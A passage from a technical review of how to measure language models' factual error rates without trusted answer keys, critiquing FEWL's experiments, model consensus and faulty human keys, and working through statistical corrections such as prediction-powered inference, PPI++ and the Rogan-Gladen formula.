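Wei and colleagues compared three ways of setting the weights on CHALE and TruthfulQA: equal, estimated in the normal way from intentionally wrong answers, and "ideal", calculated from each dataset's own true and false answers. For TruthfulQA, they counted the questions on which the answer labelled "best" scored highest.

| Weights | CHALE, GPT-3.5 | CHALE, GPT-4 | TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4 |
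|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 66.9% | 69.9% | 183 | 193 |
| Estimated | 70.4% | 73.2% | 187 | 202 |
| Ideal | 70.5% | 73.5% | 190 | 209 |

On CHALE, the estimated weights perform nearly as well as the ideal ones, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that the estimates are accurate. But the ideal weights are only about 3.6 points better than equal weights. Even though they are calculated from the correct labels, they still put 26.5% of the pairs in the wrong order, so something other than errors in the estimated weights must be limiting the method.

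Two results from the paper's appendix also suggest that the weights matter little. When Wei and colleagues kept only the GPT-4 answer with the largest expertise gap and applied no penalty, the success rate was 66.4%, compared with 65.9% for a single ordinary answer. The expertise gap barely helped pick the best of the five answers, although five answers from one model may not differ much in quality. When the penalty used random questions instead of neighbouring ones, equal weights reached 72.8% and estimated weights 73.3%, so the advantage of estimating the weights shrank from 3.3 points to about half a point. Most of FEWL's improvement over a single answer seems to come from the extra answers and the penalty.

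The similarity function is probably one limit on the accuracy of proxy scores. *The Illusion of Progress* tested how well five common text measures, using gold answers as references, separated answers that a model judge accepted from those it rejected. AUROC ranged from 0.62 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, to 0.88 for ROUGE. BERTScore reached 0.77 on Llama's answers and 0.73 on Mistral's. The study didn't include the Vectara model that FEWL uses, but it shows that a text measure can score many answers wrongly even when the reference is correct.

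The TruthfulQA counts show that FEWL beat the simpler methods, but not how well any of them worked. FEWL scored 202 and a single plain answer from GPT-4 scored 178. Wei and colleagues don't state how many questions these counts cover. If they cover all 737 that the paper gives as the dataset's size, FEWL succeeded on 27%. That could be a reasonable result if each "best" answer competed against several others, especially since some of those are labelled "good" and are also true. If it competed against a single false answer, guessing would have succeeded on half.

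### Why 98% on HaluEval is weak evidence

FEWL's highest figure comes from HaluEval, a set of 10,000 questions, each with a true answer and a false one that ChatGPT was asked to write. With GPT-3.5 as the reference, FEWL scored the true answer higher 98.2% of the time. Using a single plain reference answer gave 94.3%, and adding only the penalty raised that to 97.9%.

*Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations, points out that the true answers are much shorter than the false ones, averaging 14 characters compared with 66. About 90% of the true answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones do. An evaluator that picks whichever answer is under 25 characters, and tosses a coin when both or neither are, would be right (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%, of the time from length alone. Choosing the shorter answer would probably do even better.

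This doesn't prove that FEWL relied on length, but a rule that ignores the content gets 92.5%, so a score of 98.2% is weak evidence of an ability to detect falsehoods. Ordinary mistakes are much less obvious. In *The Illusion of Progress*, which used answers that models had generated normally, length alone had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.73 when measured against the judge's labels.

### Ranking answers and models

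Wei and colleagues also tested FEWL on answers written by models. For each TruthfulQA question, they took answers from two models and used GPT-4 as the reference.

| Pair of models | Correct order without the penalty | Correct order with FEWL |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base and GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| Flan-T5-large and GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Flan-T5-base and Flan-T5-large | 58.3% | 59.4% |

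These rates are well below those for ready-made answers. The "correct" order is based on how much closer each answer is to the nearest listed true answer than to the nearest listed false one, not on human judgment, so text similarity determines both the FEWL score and the order used to check it. The paper also omits the obvious baseline of always choosing GPT-3.5, which is much stronger than the Flan models. That baseline would have beaten FEWL if GPT-3.5 gave the better answer on more than 65% of the questions.

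For ranking whole models, Wei and colleagues used a five-option version of TruthfulQA.

| Target model | Accuracy | Average FEWL score |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 30.0% | 0.040 |
| Flan-Alpaca-large | 25.6% | 0.030 |
| Flan-Alpaca-base | 25.1% | 0.021 |
| Flan-T5-large | 24.2% | 0.020 |
| Text-davinci-003 | 19.5% | −0.003 |

The proxy scores rank the five models in the same order as the human-written answers do, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But all five models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. With 737 questions, each accuracy is uncertain by about three points. The middle three models are within 1.5 points of each other, so a second set of questions could easily put them in a different order.

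A larger flaw in the test is that Wei and colleagues describe the options as shuffled but also state that the correct choice is always (A). A model that tends to choose the first option would therefore look accurate. This may be why LLaMA, an early open model, scored 89.4% while GPT-4 scored 83.5% and GPT-3.5 only 51.4%. A reference model that always chose (A) would have worked as a perfect answer key without knowing any facts. Wei and colleagues are also unclear about which references they used, naming GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA in one sentence and three Flan models in the next. The matching order is therefore very little evidence that FEWL can rank models by factual accuracy.

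*The Metanym Game* (2026) provides newer evidence that a score can rank models without an answer key, though the score is not FEWL. It scores models on a game that has no answer key. Across twelve recent models, the game scores had a correlation of 0.982 with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.94 to 0.995. GPQA accuracy depends on reasoning as well as factual knowledge, so the result may reflect general ability more than factual reliability.

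### FEWL as a guide for training

A score that is often wrong can still be useful for choosing training examples. Wei and colleagues picked the highest-scoring listed answer to each question in 80% of TruthfulQA and trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on those answers. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to the remaining questions with the original model's.

| How the training answers were chosen | Trained model preferred |
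|---|---|
| One plain GPT-3.5 reference | 61.4% |
| One plain GPT-4 reference | 66.7% |
| FEWL with GPT-3.5 | 70.4% |
| FEWL with GPT-4 | 71.6% |
| True labels | 76.4% |

With GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL closed about half the gap between a plain reference and the true labels. Each figure is uncertain by at least seven points, because the test set has only about 150 questions and Wei and colleagues dropped those on which GPT-4's judgments were uncertain or inconsistent. GPT-4 judged which answer was more "helpful, truthful and harmless", so a more helpful answer could win without being more accurate. When GPT-4 was also the reference, it both helped to select the training answers and judged the results.

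In a related test, Wei and colleagues put five selected question-and-answer examples in the prompt instead of training the model. The examples came from 121 CHALE questions on which FEWL and a plain GPT-3.5 reference gave different answers the higher score. GPT-4 and human judges both favoured FEWL's examples about three times as often as the plain reference's (56% to 19% in one set of verdicts and 29% to 9% in the other, with the rest tied). In most of the ten comparisons printed in the paper, however, both answers are right and differ mainly in how much detail they add. In one of the others, the prompt with FEWL's examples produced the false claim that the first McDonald's outside the United States opened in Des Plaines, Illinois.

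### When consensus matches the truth

Two 2026 studies discussed earlier seem to contradict each other. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, agreement with the models' consensus correlated with accuracy at 0.998 across four models in two modes each. In *NepPlural*, three models agreed with each other on labels that native speakers rejected.

Models agreed less on the eye charts than on the Nepali labels, so stronger agreement isn't the explanation. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.37 for the eye charts in the models' fast modes and 0.53 in their slower "thinking" modes, compared with 0.72 for the Nepali labels. In fast mode, all four models reported the same direction for only 32% of the symbols.

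The consensus on the eye charts was accurate because the models made different mistakes. The hardest chart had 61 copies of the letter E, all pointing up. Claude and Gemini read none of them correctly in fast mode, and average accuracy across the eight combinations of model and mode was 50%. But when Claude misread a letter in the study, it usually answered "down", while Gemini usually answered "right", so the wrong votes were split and "up" could still get the most votes. If both models had usually given the same wrong answer, the vote on this chart would have been close to a tie.

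The 0.998 rests on far fewer independent tests than the study's 50,420 judgements. Those judgements came from only six charts of this kind, and on the four where every symbol pointed the same way, models usually gave a single answer for the whole chart. If the consensus had been wrong on one of the six charts, a model that read every symbol correctly would have agreed with it only 83% of the time.

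The consensus also included the answers of the models it was used to score, which raises their agreement with it. As an extreme example, suppose three models each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly and err independently. Each model would agree with the majority of all three on 79% of the questions, but with the majority of the other two on only 58%, with ties broken at random. The effect is smaller with eight sets of answers, and the study describes its result as a slight upper bound.

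Comparing a model's answers only with each other would have failed on the eye charts. In fast mode, Gemini gave the same direction for every symbol in 96% of its attempts at the uniform charts, but its overall accuracy was 43%.

The table compares the Nepali study's three procedures by kappa and macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels and counts rare labels as much as common ones. The human labels are the majority verdicts of three native speakers on 300 comments.

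| Procedure | Agreement among models (kappa) | Each model against human labels (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 20 to 50 comments, persona required | 0.17 | 0.32–0.39 |
| One comment at a time, persona required | 0.72 | 0.47–0.49 |
| One comment at a time, "no persona" allowed | 0.65 | 0.67–0.75 |

(The scores of 0.75 to 0.86 given earlier for the last procedure cover only labels on which two native speakers agreed.)

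An evaluator could have used low agreement to spot the batched labels, which were the least accurate. But the procedure with the highest agreement didn't produce the most accurate labels. Native speakers found no persona in 116 of the 300 comments (39%), so when the instructions required one, every model was bound to get all 116 wrong. The same models did well on comments where two native speakers had both chosen a persona, scoring between 0.83 and 0.86.

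On the eye charts, the correct direction was always one of the options. Before collecting answers, an evaluator can make sure the correct answer is always an option by allowing replies such as "none of these" or "I don't know".

The consensus also serves a different purpose in each study. Accuracy on the eye charts ranged from 43% to 97%, so even a rough measure could rank the models. The three models that labelled the Nepali comments one at a time, with a persona required, scored within 0.02 of each other, which left almost nothing to rank. An evaluator there needed to know the level of error, which the consensus understates when models make the same mistakes.

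### Errors in the human key

Human-written answers can be wrong, just as other models' answers can, but all these comparisons treat the human answers as correct. As in the earlier example of a key that is wrong on 2% of questions, mistakes in the key account for few of a weak model's apparent errors but many of a strong model's.

A key with about that many errors is realistic. Bang and colleagues had a model write the gold answers for their Wikipedia questions, and 97.2% of the subset they checked were correct. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more problems in SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of short factual questions. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they compared the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 12% of them: 101 because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers, and another 44 because the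 sources disagreed about a number.

The 12% includes ambiguous questions and leaves out answers that Haas and colleagues corrected instead of removing, so it isn't an error rate for the original key. Their earlier steps also favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty answers in the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose modestly, from 54.0% to 56.5% after the removals and to 58.4% once the key accepted a range for numerical answers. A range suits questions such as the longitude of Lilongwe, for which more than one decimal figure is correct.

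Even a simple question can have more than one right answer. One question in CHALE is which ventriloquist won *America's Got Talent*, and the listed answer is Terry Fator, who won in 2007. In Wei and colleagues' examples, one model answered Darci Lynne Farmer, another ventriloquist, who won in 2017.

The largest corrections come from physics, where the questions require calculation more than recall. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks. For three of these, the physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and found only four real mistakes by the model. In the other 148, the question or its reference solution was faulty, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

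The reviewers removed 57 of the 300 questions in these three sets, or 19%, even though they had checked only the ones that the model kept failing. That share is a better guide to how common faulty questions are than those 152 cases, which were all apparent failures. On a fourth benchmark, about condensed matter, the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. After that, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on it fell from 39% to 13%.

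#### When the models agree against the key

If most models give the same answer and the key has a different one, either side could be wrong. Three audits checked such cases:

| Audit | How strongly the models agreed against the key | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity questions | At least half chose the same other answer | Key wrong in 24% of cases, right in 65% |
| Medical questions | All twelve missed the question, and at least eight chose the same other answer | Key wrong, outdated or disputable in 63% |
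| MMLU-Pro (Bradley) | At least 36 of 37 chose the same other answer | Key wrong or incomplete in six of seven |

The cybersecurity figures come from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which checked about 1,000 questions against official sources such as vulnerability databases. *From Small to Large* (2026) provides the medical figures. The answer key was wrong more often when the models agreed more strongly, but the subjects and standards of proof also differed. The medical auditor was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5, so it may make the same mistakes as the models whose answers it upheld. The key counted as wrong only if a second reviewer, instructed to defend it, also rejected it. This reviewer's own answer matched the models' in 45 of the 94 cases.

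The cybersecurity result is more worrying for an evaluator, because when a majority of models contradicted the answer key, the key was right almost three times as often as it was wrong.

Flawed questions distort error rates more than rankings. When the medical study removed all 125 questions with doubtful keys, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points, but the twelve models kept the same order, except for two that had been tied. Among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, the audit found that the key was wrong on only four and outdated on two. Another 15 had an equally good alternative answer, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed.

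#### A model that corrected its examiners

Experts can be wrong even about problems they wrote themselves. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a solution by its contributor. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra was initially marked wrong on several of them. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was right on every problem whose solution was corrected. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

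Chandra and colleagues don't give the exact number of corrected solutions. If there were four, grading against the original key would have given the model an error rate of 10% instead of 2%, and most of its apparent errors would have been mistakes in the experts' solutions.

Corrections of this kind also tend to favour the model. Researchers re-examine a solution when a strong model contradicts it, but have little reason to when the model's answer matches. If the expert and the model both followed the same faulty formula from the literature, the error would stay in the key and the model's wrong answer would be marked correct. Checking a random sample of all the solutions would avoid this bias.

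Errors in the human-written answer key can make a proxy look worse than it is. If the reference models are right about a medical question and the key is wrong, a comparison with the key counts this as a failure of the proxy. A gap of two or three points between the error rates measured with the proxy and with the key may therefore come from errors in either one, and only new evidence about the disputed questions can show which.

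### The evidence for each task

FEWL's experiments don't estimate error rates or test whether a single cut-off can flag wrong answers across different questions. The evidence on those two tasks comes from other methods.

| Task | Most favourable result | Less favourable result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a true answer from a false one | Wei and colleagues: 73% of pairs on CHALE and 98% on HaluEval | The same method: 59% to 65% on pairs of answers written by models | Ready-made false answers can be easy to spot, and a simple length rule gets 92.5% on HaluEval |
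| Flagging single wrong answers | Gorbett and Jana: AUROC of 0.90 on school maths when a stronger model also solves the problem | Qiu and colleagues: worse than chance with the largest expert | The best available model has no stronger model to check it |
| Ranking models | *The Metanym Game*: correlation of 0.98 with science accuracy; CrossCheckGPT: 0.98 with human labels on image descriptions | CrossCheckGPT: 0.50 on the same images against a different ranking | Tests cover about ten models each, and models related to a reference can gain an advantage |
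| Estimating an error rate | Eye charts: within four points of the true rate in the three settings compared earlier | *NepPlural*: strong agreement on labels that were wrong for at least 39% of comments | Shared mistakes lower the estimate, and nothing in the models' answers shows by how much |

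## Correcting a proxy score with a small human-checked sample

People can check a random sample of the target model's answers to measure how far off a proxy's estimate of the error rate is, then correct the estimate. This works even if the models' errors are correlated, because people compare the sampled answers with the truth rather than with other models' answers.

### One sample, two corrections

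Suppose a target model has answered 2,200 questions, and a proxy, such as disagreement with a reference model, flags some of the answers as wrong. The evaluator picks 200 answers at random for people to check. On the other 2,000, the proxy flags 12%. On the 200 checked answers, the results are:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags the answer | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Proxy doesn't flag it | 20 | 154 | 174 |
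| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

People find that 20% of the checked answers are wrong, but the proxy flags only 13% of them. The first correction adds this gap to the proxy's rate on the unchecked answers:

error rate = 12% + (20% − 13%) = 19%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method of the same name based on this idea. The method requires no assumptions about how the proxy works or why it fails. If the human-checked sample is random, the estimate is right on average, even with a useless proxy.

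The second correction uses the sample to learn how the proxy behaves. It flags 20 of the 40 wrong answers, so its *sensitivity* is 50%. It also flags 6 of the 160 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.75%, so its *specificity* is 96.25%. If e is the error rate, the proxy should flag a share 0.5e + 0.0375(1 − e) of all answers. Setting this equal to 12% and solving for e gives

error rate = (12% − 3.75%) / (50% − 3.75%) = 17.8%

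This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, first published for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The denominator, 0.4625 here, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a model's failure rate and assumes that the judge does better than guessing. The formula can still give a negative error rate, as it would here if the proxy flagged only 3% of a very accurate target's answers. The evaluator would then have to report zero.

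The Rogan-Gladen formula needs yes/no flags. Prediction-powered inference also accepts graded scores, such as the share of reference models that disagree with the target.

### How much the proxy adds

To find the margin of error for prediction-powered inference, the evaluator subtracts the proxy's label from the human label for each checked answer. The result is +1 for each of the 20 missed errors, −1 for each of the 6 false alarms and 0 for the other 174. These differences have a variance of 0.125, and the proxy's labels on the 2,000 unchecked answers have a variance of 0.106, so

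standard error = √(0.125/200 + 0.106/2000) = 0.026

The 95% interval is 19% plus or minus 5.1 points, or about 14% to 24%. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points. Reaching a standard error of 2.6 points without the proxy would take about 236 human labels. The correction removes the proxy's bias, but because the proxy is weak, scoring 2,000 extra answers with it saves only about 36 human labels.

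The Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, which is larger than that from ignoring the proxy and using the human labels alone. The method uses the human labels only to measure the proxy's behaviour, and it has just 40 wrong answers to estimate the proxy's sensitivity. Dividing by 0.4625 then more than doubles any error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

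A tuned version called PPI++ does better than both by giving the proxy only as much influence as it deserves:

error rate = human rate + λ × (proxy rate on unchecked answers − proxy rate on checked answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the proxy. In the example, the best λ is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 19.4% with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

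The number of human labels saved grows quickly as the proxy improves. The next table keeps the 40 wrong and 160 right answers but changes the proxy. The second row is the worked example. In the other rows, the proxy flags the same share of the unchecked answers as of the checked ones. The last column shows how many human labels would be needed without a proxy to match the precision of PPI++.

| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Standard error, first correction | Standard error, PPI++ | Standard error, Rogan-Gladen | Equivalent human labels |
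|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 40 of 160 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points | 13.3 points | 209 |
| 20 of 40 | 6 of 160 | 2.6 points | 2.4 points | 4.3 points | 276 |
| 32 of 40 | 4 of 160 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 points | 490 |
| 38 of 40 | 2 of 160 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 995 |

With the worst proxy, the first correction is less precise than the human labels alone, while PPI++ nearly ignores the proxy and loses nothing.

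Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar savings in scientific data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with predictions from an image model and 449 without. Across six such problems, the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%.

### Tests with model judges

Recent studies apply these corrections to models that act as judges. The arithmetic is the same when the flag comes from comparing an answer with a reference model's answer.

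Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, running the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 accuracy levels from 0% to 100%. Each run had 1,000 answers to evaluate and 200 checked answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out.

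An interval can be reliable and still too wide to be useful. Chen and colleagues used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's replies to those of three other models. They had 414 to 494 human votes per pair and treated a random 10% as the checked sample. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The usual formula would give a width of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 checked human votes alone. Using the judges therefore saved no human labels here, which is unsurprising because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

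Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even when the target model is wrong about half the time, which is the easiest case. A judge with 90% for both helps if the target's error rate is between 17% and 83%. For a 5% error rate, the judge needs about 96%. None of seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks measure which reply people prefer, so a judge of factual answers could do better or worse.

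Correcting the rates can also introduce errors into a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data and counted how often the full ranking matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Share of votes checked | Right order, raw verdicts | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
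| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the chatbots nearly correctly, and correcting them with only a few human votes added more error from noise than it removed from bias.

### How many answers to check

The number of answers people must check depends on the width of the interval, the error rate and the quality of the proxy. Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points for a target with a 20% error rate, and has proxy scores for 2,000 answers outside the human-checked sample. Without a proxy, people would have to check about 680 answers. PPI++ would reduce that to about 520 using the proxy in the worked example, 300 using the one that catches 32 of 40 errors, and 115 using the one that catches 38.

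Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a case in which about 200 checked answers give an interval less than 10 points wide. That sample size is a poor general guide, because the judge's acceptance rate in that case implies a true accuracy of zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge evaluated a model with an accuracy of one third, their formula would require almost 900 checked answers, split evenly between right and wrong, for an interval 10 points wide. Estimating the accuracy from human labels alone would take about 340.

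The precision of the Rogan-Gladen estimate depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the checked sample as well as the sample's size. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, estimating the judge's two error rates, and then collecting more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty. In the worked example, about 67 wrong and 133 right answers would be close to the best mix, but this would reduce the standard error only from 4.3 to 4.1 points. Finding 67 wrong answers by random sampling would also require checking about 335 answers. The strategy makes more sense when the evaluator already has a collection of human-checked answers.

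A reasonable approach is to check 100 or 200 random answers first, measure how well the proxy does on them, and use the result to plan the remaining checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this planning. If the evaluator only needs to know whether a model meets a limit, such as an error rate below 5%, a hypothesis test may be more useful than a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small checked sample and builds a test that keeps the risk of a false positive below a chosen level.

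### Samples that aren't random

If human checkers see only the answers that the proxy flags, they will never find the errors that it misses. In the worked example, 20 of the 26 flagged answers, or 77%, are wrong. An evaluator who checked only flagged answers and assumed that the rest were right would report an error rate of 12% × 0.77, or about 9%.

The evaluator can correct for uneven sampling if the sampling rates are known. If people check medical questions at twice the rate of other questions, each checked medical answer should count half as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of their method for uneven sampling. The evaluator must also choose the proxy before using the human labels. Choosing the cut-off that best matches the 200 labels would make the proxy look more accurate on those answers than it is on the other 2,000.

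A sample that is harder than the full set can raise the first correction's estimate without changing Rogan-Gladen's. Suppose 80 of the 200 checked answers are wrong instead of 40, but the proxy still flags half of the wrong answers and 3.75% of the right ones. The gap between the human and proxy rates grows to almost 18 points, and the first correction gives about 30%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 17.8%, because it uses the sample only to estimate how often the proxy flags wrong and right answers.

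Lee and colleagues and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) both confirmed this advantage in simulations. In the latter's tests, Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while *Causal Judge Evaluation*'s own method was off by up to 14 points when the checked sample had a different share of right answers. But the advantage disappears if the proxy's sensitivity or specificity changes with difficulty, which is likely with reference models because they also make more mistakes on hard questions.

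### Errors that differ between models or topics

Reusing one model's correction for others would save a lot of checking, but it can reintroduce the bias towards related models. Suppose two targets both have a 20% error rate, and the proxy flags half of the first target's errors but only a quarter of the second's, because the second shares mistakes with the reference. With the same false-alarm rate as before, the proxy flags 13% of the first target's answers and 8% of the second's. If the evaluator measures the proxy's accuracy only on the first target and applies it to both, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives error rates of 20% and 9.2%. Adding the first target's 7-point gap between true and flagged rates to both flagged rates gives 20% and 15%.

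*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger distortion on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
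| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the raw score's error and gave a confidence interval that lay entirely on the side of the wrong model. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated the difference threefold. PPI++ should be right on average over random samples, so part of the overestimate may come from an unlucky sample.

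Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and not using the same correction for different models if their values clearly differ. A shared correction can still mislead when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were nearly equal.

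Evaluators don't always have the labels to check this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 human-checked pairs to correct GPT-5.4's judgements on whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Some of these compared two human reviewers. The checked sample had no such pairs, and the paper acknowledges that it couldn't test whether the same error rates applied to them.

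The same problem arises across topics within a single model. A random sample corrects the overall error rate even if the proxy catches most errors in science and few in history. But adding the overall gap to each topic's proxy rate would overstate the target's error rate in science and understate it in history. An evaluator who wants a rate for each topic needs enough checked answers in each one.

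### Questions people can't check

Leaving out sampled answers that people can't judge limits the result to questions they can check. Suppose they can't judge 30 of 200 answers and find 34 errors among the other 170. The error rate is 20% on the questions they could check, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 17% to 32%. Checking more answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. More proxy scores wouldn't either, because nobody can measure how the proxy behaves on the questions people can't check. Those questions are also likely to be the hardest, so their error rate is probably higher.

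*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is designed for cases where no trusted answers exist. It has models challenge each other's work and turns the outcomes into a ranking, not an error rate.
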